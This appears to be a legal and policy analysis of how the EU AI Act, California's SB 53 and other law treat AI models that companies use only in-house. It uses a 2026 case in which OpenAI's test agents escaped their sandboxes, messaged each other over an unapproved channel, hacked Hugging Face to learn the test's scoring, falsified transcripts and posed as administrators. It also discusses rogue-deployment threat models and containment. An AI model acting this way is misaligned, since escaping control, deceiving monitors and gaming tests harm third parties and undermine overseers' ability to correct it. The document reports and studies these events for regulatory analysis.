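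A provider may have to notify the Commission even before training begins. It should estimate the model's training compute before the run, and if the total will exceed 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. Suppose a company decides on 10 February 2027 to start a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations on 1 March, and plans to release the model in November. It must notify the Commission by 24 February, and its risk duties cover all in-house use between March and November.

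If the company cancelled the release in September, it would become unclear whether its duties still applied. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines describes notification as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market", and the cancelled model would no longer fit that description. The company might argue that its duties had ended, although the model would be just as capable and employees might be using it more. The law firm Orrick compared the draft and final guidelines in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It notes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but it found no significant explanation in the final text.

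Companies that have signed the Code of Practice undertake to continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and the Code's definition of use includes a company's own use. They must examine whether a model could automate AI research, which the Code lists as a source of systemic risk. They also prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, and Pistillo quotes two parts of it that concern in-house use. One describes how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The other describes how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. If a secret model helped to improve a released one, the AI Office could therefore learn something about the secret model from the released model's report.

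The Code still does not extend to models outside the Act. But fewer models count as never released than it might appear, because the guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Suppose a company makes two versions from one run, one with safeguards for customers and one without them for its own researchers. On the Commission's approach these are a single model, so the duties that come with release should cover the researchers' version too. To keep an in-house model free of those duties, the company would have to release nothing from that run. That would be expensive, but a company might do it for a model it considered too dangerous or too valuable to sell.

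### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The power to evaluate models before release is useful for those that will be put on the market, but it does not settle whether the Commission could demand access to a model that will never be released.

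The AI Office sent its first information requests to model providers in late August. They covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release, according to *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the company Unless. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, along with more than 30 other suppliers. But according to Unless, the Commission did not name the recipients, and the group of more than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. The question about theft could lead to a dispute over unreleased models, since thieves might prefer their weights to those of an older public model. A company that left its unreleased models out of its answer would in effect be taking the position that the Act does not cover them.

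The dispute became more pressing after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July attack on Hugging Face. In response, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argued in September that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly, and that companies should not assume otherwise. In October, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argued that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not require reports of future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but it may have done so voluntarily or because a released model was also involved, so this does not show that the company accepts that the Act covers its in-house models.

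The Commission bases its enforcement on its own guidelines, but they do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. It might do so if the Commission fined a company over a model used only in-house and the company challenged the fine. The Court would then have to decide whether Recital 97 clarifies the phrase "placing on the market" or stretches it too far.

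## The Hugging Face attack as a test of the law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never released drove most of the attack, so the case tests how far the law applies to models before release.

### What happened

The agents were taking an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says in its August technical report that staff had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full capabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept it off the internet. Agents began to get out on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues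 OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had also accessed five customer datasets.

Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. These figures are approximate because the investigators lacked a small part of the records and relied heavily on AI tools to read the rest.

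Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside the company's network. The next day, OpenAI staff realised that their agents were probably responsible for the attack, which had ended a week earlier.

Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers but ran here with fewer safeguards than the commercial version. The other was an internal-only research model that had, in OpenAI's words, the "broadest confirmed role". In an online update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that the "pre-release model" in its first announcement was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The correction matters legally because SB 53 would never have required a transparency report for a model OpenAI kept in-house.

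### Was it a critical safety incident?

OpenAI had to report the attack to California within 15 days only if it was a critical safety incident under SB 53. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident, all involving a frontier model. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests but does not prove that its training took more than 10^26 operations. The analysis below assumes that it did.

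Stealing or tampering with a model's weights counts if it "results in death or bodily injury". The agents took data and credentials from Hugging Face, and nobody has reported that they took a frontier model's weights or injured anyone.

A developer must also report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of several listed things, two of which closely describe the attack: carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. The definition covers risks from developing and using a model, so the fact that the model was unreleased would not have exempted OpenAI. The attack fell short only in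 scale. If Hugging Face had spent $20 million on repairs, that would have been 2% of the required damage, and any fall in its share value would not have counted.

"Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" is also reportable. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but again no injury is known.

Only the deception clause requires no harm. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

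The act's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to its deception clause. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated it in July by reporting that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If OpenAI had lost control of the agents and they had then injured someone, it would have had to report the incident even though it happened during a safety evaluation.

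The exclusion also covers only evaluations designed to bring out "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, but OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. The agents were supposed to attack target software provided in the test, not the network they were running on. OpenAI calls what they did unintended.

A company could argue that any hacking test with the safeguards off invites a model to defeat whatever controls it meets. But that reading would excuse a real escape during a test of almost any dangerous skill. The exclusion also does not mention training, and OpenAI's agents began leaving each other unapproved messages during training runs in May.

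Whether the agents deceived OpenAI is harder to decide. Wijk and colleagues found that agents extensively researched how to alter the transcripts of their work, because they wrongly expected the scoring software to search them for cheating. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained some falsified entries. Developers read transcripts to see what their agents are doing, so falsifying them looks like subverting the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get a better score, and that grading a test is not monitoring. It would have more trouble explaining away the agents that posed as administrators of an internal service, because restricting who can act as an administrator is plainly a control.

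The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the act gives no baseline for measuring one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) might help the state, because it calls the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. But Wijk and colleagues saw only small-scale falsification, and most of the danger seems to have come from the hacking rather than the deception.

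The deception clause therefore arguably applied, but California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a report would have been due on 4 August. It might not have revealed much. Apart from the question about in-house use, the state's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The public would not have seen the report, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law.

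SB 53 also imposes duties that apply whether or not the attack meets its definition of an incident. OpenAI had to follow its own published framework, including the part on in-house risk, and could face a penalty for a breach even if it harmed nobody. So OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack and still have violated the act in how it ran the test.

### How the definition narrowed in 2025

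An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described in a July analysis, would probably have required a report. In September, the committee listed the changes legislators had since made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

| Kind of incident | Bill in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | Does the attack fit the enacted text? |
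|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | No harm needed | Must cause death or bodily injury | No |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Deceiving the developer | No added risk needed | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

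The change to the loss-of-control clause made the most difference. The agents copied private data and took credentials that Hugging Face then had to replace, and it is hard to argue that this did not damage the company's property rights. Under the July bill, OpenAI would have sent its report to the Attorney General, who instead had to open an investigation to get the facts.

The exclusion for evaluations was already in the July text, before the later amendments. Those amendments kept part of the wider definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, where access to weights still counts if it damages property. The definition there determines which employees the act protects and does not extend the duty to report.

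Other amendments reduced what outsiders would learn about unreleased models. The earlier bill required developers to publish their assessments of in-house risk, but the law requires them only to send summaries to the state in confidence. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. When Newsom signed the bill, Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that it had grown weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

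One argument for narrowing the definition was that, if any property damage counted, a developer might have to report an agent that deleted one customer's files, and the Office of Emergency Services must review every report a developer submits. But the enacted text covers almost nothing between a trivial accident and a disaster, and the Hugging Face attack falls in that range.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong, though more work remained. By September he was more critical, and Pho reports that he thought Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign a narrower law. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

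SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut a model down in place before they began training it. It would also have set penalties for property damage and theft. The maximum for a first offence was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing to train.

### California's lawsuit

SB 53's duties add to those under existing law and do not limit existing remedies. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that the Legislature meant the act to be the only check on frontier developers.

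On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. He also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

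The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and California courts accept most laws as a basis. In principle, a breach of the framework that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow could count as an unlawful practice.

Courts have judged unfairness in several ways, including by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI would probably argue that its tests were useful because a company needs to know how well its models can hack before it can design safeguards against hacking. The state could answer that OpenAI should have run the same tests in a more secure environment.

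To prove fraud under this law, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer relied on them. Bonta points to assurances that OpenAI conducted its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

To prove a public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. This is hard to show for the attack because its main victim was one company. Bonta therefore presents OpenAI's continuing tests as a danger to everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and lists other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. OpenAI could object that a risk of future attacks does not yet interfere with anyone's rights.

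Both claims are likely to involve a dispute about what OpenAI knew before the attack, and much of the evidence is in its technical report. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. After a security alert on 27 June, on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service, and took the service offline. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, four days before agents compromised Hugging Face.

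OpenAI's August statements outline a defence. They describe an escape through a previously unknown flaw and say the controls it bypassed reflected the company's understanding of the threat at the time. The leaders who handled the July response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI also reported no effect on its customers' data and described new restrictions on internet access, stricter isolation and closer monitoring. But it conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

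According to Bonta, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. But in OpenAI's timeline, an internal alert led its staff to the evidence, and they then contacted Hugging Face.

California is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, and order restitution and the surrender of any profits from the practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

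The court orders could matter more than the penalties. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests to a particular standard or to report every escape to the state, neither of which SB 53 requires. Such an order would bind OpenAI but none of its competitors.

### Other attorneys general and computer-crime law

Attorneys general from 15 other states have written to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They demanded that the company keep its records of the attack, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show such tests were safe. The letter raises possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. It does not compel OpenAI to stop testing, but it puts the company on notice that destroying evidence could count against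 it later.

Pennsylvania's announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which contradicts the company's account. Consumer-protection law can apply whether or not OpenAI released the model, because it concerns how a business behaves and what it tells people.

Computer-crime law fits the attack poorly, even though the agents did what it forbids. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing deliberately would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the Act's main hacking offences require intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, so they would have to prove that a person or OpenAI intended the unauthorised access, and the company maintains that no human directed the attack.

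Carelessness would not be enough, because even the Act's offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if managers had learned that agents were inside Hugging Face and let them continue, but according to OpenAI's timeline, staff linked the agents to the attack only after it was over.

Hugging Face could also sue for its own losses without proving intent, by arguing that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care. But a victim would need to know whom to sue, and might not find out if its attacker never came forward.

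### Duties before harm and liability after it

General law covers some developers that SB 53 leaves out, because general law has no computing or revenue thresholds and applies whether or not a model has been released. If AI agents run by a company below SB 53's computing threshold attacked a hospital's computers, California could still sue the company for creating a public nuisance.

But a lawsuit is slower than incident reporting. California filed its complaint 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. If the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The state has also had trouble getting information. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, and alleges that OpenAI responded with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted messages.

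A duty to report would not guarantee full information either. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, which are also the usual starting points for a lawsuit. But with a reporting duty, the state can penalise a company for failing to report an incident without proving that the incident harmed anyone.

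Liability after harm depends on someone noticing the harm. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and could announce it. A smaller company might have missed it, and an escape that stays inside the developer's own network may have no outside victim. Such an escape can still be a valuable warning, since OpenAI's agents had compromised an internal service by late June, about two weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

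The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful, but also a reason to disclose less. OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts and published a detailed report, and California can use what these disclosures revealed against the company. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. A legal duty to report would apply equally to companies that are willing to disclose and those that are not, provided the law's definition covered the incident.

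Such a definition is hard to write in advance because legislators have to describe accidents that have not happened yet. Every company it covers also has to pay to comply, even if its models never cause trouble. In 2025 California's legislators focused on deaths and billion-dollar losses, but the following year's attack involved stolen data and no known injuries. A court can judge an event that nobody predicted, but it can do much less about the disasters that SB 53 describes. A developer might be unable to pay for a billion dollars of damage, and a court order cannot undo more than 50 deaths.

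## What is known about in-house use at the leading AI companies

OpenAI publicly mentioned the research model behind the Hugging Face attack only because the attack forced it to. Most other facts about in-house use come from company publications or from METR, which several companies have allowed to study their unreleased models. Both sources became far more detailed in the second half of 2026.

### How long staff have a model before release

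OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The known periods of in-house use before 2026 models were announced or released are shorter, but most of these figures are minimums. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

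Anthropic then let selected organisations use the model but kept it from the general public for more than four months, according to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. The two delays differ legally because giving partners a model for their own work counts as deployment under SB 53. The duty to publish a transparency report could therefore begin when the first partner got access, months before the general public did.

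A later Anthropic model also existed for a similar period before its release. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR found an early version substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. A working version therefore existed by 23 September, but staff may have begun relying on it before or after that date.

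OpenAI's Astra also spent weeks in-house. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of AI use inside the company, researchers were running training experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July. *Path to Astra*, published six weeks later on 1 September, describes OpenAI's safeguards for releasing the model. Most of the early experiments tested security improvements, so they count more as development and testing than as in-house use.

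Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal system called Model 2 and no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Unless Anthropic releases Model 2, SB 53 will not require a transparency report for it.

### How far ahead the unreleased models are

A two-month wait matters more when models are improving quickly, so the gap in capability is as important as the gap in time. One way to measure the capability gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam marking that estimates candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this puts models and benchmarks on one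 scale and lets analysts score a model that has been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

In the method's usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI scores can be compared with each other but not directly with Epoch's public scores.

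METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI scores for both released and unreleased models. Its appendix lists one unreleased model from 2022 and three from 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 4 scored 178.6 on AECI, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, both of which Anthropic had already released.

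Model 4 was therefore 4.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5, about twice the gap between the two released models. If a were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, Model 4 should score about 60% on a benchmark where Opus 5.5 scores 50%.

Model 4's lead over the newest released model may have shrunk four days after METR published its assessment, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. An early version of Mythos 5.2 appears in the assessment as "Model 3 Early". Readers also cannot tell from a high score whether staff were using Model 4 for real work.

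Leaving out unreleased models also makes progress look slower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see steady improvement apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. Including internal models makes that account hard to defend and raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate, the figure in a previous Anthropic system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), to about 1.9 times. A regulator who learns about models only at release would be relying on the lower estimate.

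### What the companies use AI for

Much of the documented in-house use is AI research. In September, OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of coding agents, and in November it updated them under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The table combines the September figures with later ones from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
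|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, completed without help | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, completed without help | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent workdays of eight hours for each human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

At $2,400 a day, the median researcher would use about $600,000 of AI over 250 working days. OpenAI runs its own models and so does not pay list prices, but an outside laboratory would have to spend roughly that much to work in the same way. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

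Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model). In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring, and one team had stopped holding the office hours where it helped colleagues with failed experiments. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the output.

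Success rates may have risen because the models improved, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with unclear outcomes. The figures also included tasks in which people had stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. In interviews, they credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In response to a hypothetical question in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months' access to frontier agents.

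Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that its AI, Claude, leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

These figures strongly suggest that OpenAI uses AI "extensively" in-house, the word that triggers a review under SB 53. But the clause applies to each frontier model, and the figures combine all models. Customers can use Codex too, so some of the 5.7 agent workdays may come from models that OpenAI has already released. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from the table whether staff were using a particular unreleased model extensively.

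### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Hours and spending measure how much AI a company uses, which may not match how much AI speeds up its research. METR tried to estimate that speedup at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, a small team reviewed benchmark results, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

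The team plotted AECI scores over time and fitted two straight lines, one before October 2025 and one after. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. METR estimated it at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would make a year's worth of its earlier progress in a little over six months.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were treated, and it fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. Most of the evidence is about tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended research could be slower.

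METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace rose by 90% and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. But nobody tested this by having some Anthropic teams work without AI for months.

The speed-up was larger than some people close to the work had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

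Anthropic had already published its own estimate, which differed from what it told METR in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions can be accurate, but a reader of the public one would probably have imagined a number well below 1.97.

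### Safeguards for staff use

The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, published in December 2025, includes survey answers from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI said that external safety tests took place after broad in-house use began. Another company said it ran all its tests before broad in-house use. A third said that it had completed only its tests for hacking, scheming (secretly working against the developer's aims) and situational awareness (such as recognising a test) before that point.

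The companies' formal requirements for in-house use varied just as much. One said it had none, while another applied the same risk management as it did to releases. Some gave staff access to "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse dangerous requests, only for a limited time and a legitimate research need. One kept logs of all in-house inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

In its answer, OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. It said that models that reached the framework's "Critical" level, or that it expected to reach that level, would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release them. It added that it had no such model.

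On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking skills, and it moved work on the model into more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%. Because the restrictions applied to one class of model, researchers could shift computing power to others. They gave other models 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

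In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of in-house use before deploying a model widely among its staff.

OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face attack. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. The paper described a full safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, as an aspiration for now.

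OpenAI's new rules, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, staff keep models in sandboxes. Before and during internal deployment, they test whether the model behaves as intended and monitor it closely. For external deployment, they add protection against misuse by customers.

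日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that OpenAI trains models in development without an internet connection. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI's review before staff use is stricter than SB 53 requires. It happens at a definite point, the start of in-house use, while the law requires a review only once that use becomes extensive. OpenAI could drop the review by changing its policy, but California could penalise it for skipping the review while it remained in the company's SB 53 framework.

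Anthropic's August report shows how easily in-house use can fall outside a rule designed for customers. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. It first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its contractors' conversations, of which there were 133 million, according to The Next Web. Even if contractors are third parties under SB 53, their access would not count as deployment if its main purpose was to help develop the models.

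Few companies have published plans for an AI that escapes. Guidelight AI Standards, a group that assesses AI companies, graded five of them on their published containment plans, according to the design company ZURB. OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mostly because it had paused work after an incident and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta came last, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had any plan. The grades cover only what companies publish. A company may have a legal reason to publish little, since it could face a deceptive-marketing claim if it breaks a specific promise. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public assurances about oversight.

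### How well companies assess their own risks

A framework's value depends on the quality of the assessments behind it. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the risk from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had reached the top scores on most of its autonomy tests. METR objected to the small sample and the survey's framing, and pointed out that research could speed up a great deal before a model could replace a researcher.

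In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report's conclusion that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Thresholds like this one can decide what a company has to do under SB 53, because the company's framework may call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. If the company concludes that a model is just below the threshold, those safeguards do not apply. METR could question Anthropic's judgment because Anthropic had shared private data with it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of any such assessment, which may not contain enough detail for the office to disagree with the company's conclusion.

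### How in-house use could cause harm

A model can be stolen even if no one is using it. Its weights are files, and a thief who copied them could run the model anywhere and train away its safeguards. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that merely storing the weights of a powerful enough model could therefore pose an unacceptable risk. Withholding a dangerous model from customers does not prevent theft. Keeping a company's best model secret may even leave defenders less prepared, because they would not know what the thief had acquired.

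Employees could also misuse a model. They may have access to versions without the refusals and filters that customers get, and they know how the company's systems work. An engineer with such a version could ask it for working malware or use it to look for ways around the company's own security. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that companies report signs of insider threats mainly to regulators in confidence, because publishing them could help the insiders.

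An AI could act against its developer's wishes even if no human did anything wrong. Agents that do research need permission to edit code, start experiments and use large amounts of computing power, and an agent trying to avoid oversight could use the same permissions. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises that study's finding that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

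That finding is about what agents could plausibly begin, which is much less than a lasting takeover of a company's computers. Agents have since escaped their developer's controls in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low in August.

In-house use could also speed up development in ways outsiders cannot see. A company might use its best model to build a better one, then use that model to build the next. With each generation, the company would have more reason to keep its best model private, because selling access would also help competitors. The intervals between models are already short. According to dates METR collected, Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months. It had already trained Model 4 when it published a system card for Mythos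 5.2, which had begun as Model 3.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a model's release can be risky unless the company also delays development and in-house use. Its examples include Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and the US export controls that delayed Claude Fable. If a company delays only the release, it still benefits from the model and can keep improving it, while everyone else has less time to prepare for what comes next.

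### The case for treating in-house use as safer

A company knows who its employees are. It can check their backgrounds, log what they do, dismiss them for breaking the rules, and withdraw a model from all of them within minutes. A few hundred researchers working on monitored computers are less likely to exploit a flaw in a dangerous model than millions of customers who are harder to identify.

In-house use also makes release safer, because engineers who work with a model every day find faults that a short set of tests would miss. A rule that delayed all staff use could leave those faults for customers to find. OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and help build defences against dangerous agents.

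These arguments are strongest when the risk is misuse. A company can vet its engineers, but that does little to control an agent that departs from its instructions. People also supervise less closely as agents do more of the work. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once in October, and nobody can read the work of four agents as closely as their own. Companies therefore have to rely on sandboxes, permissions and automatic monitoring to keep the setting controlled, and OpenAI's controls failed in July.

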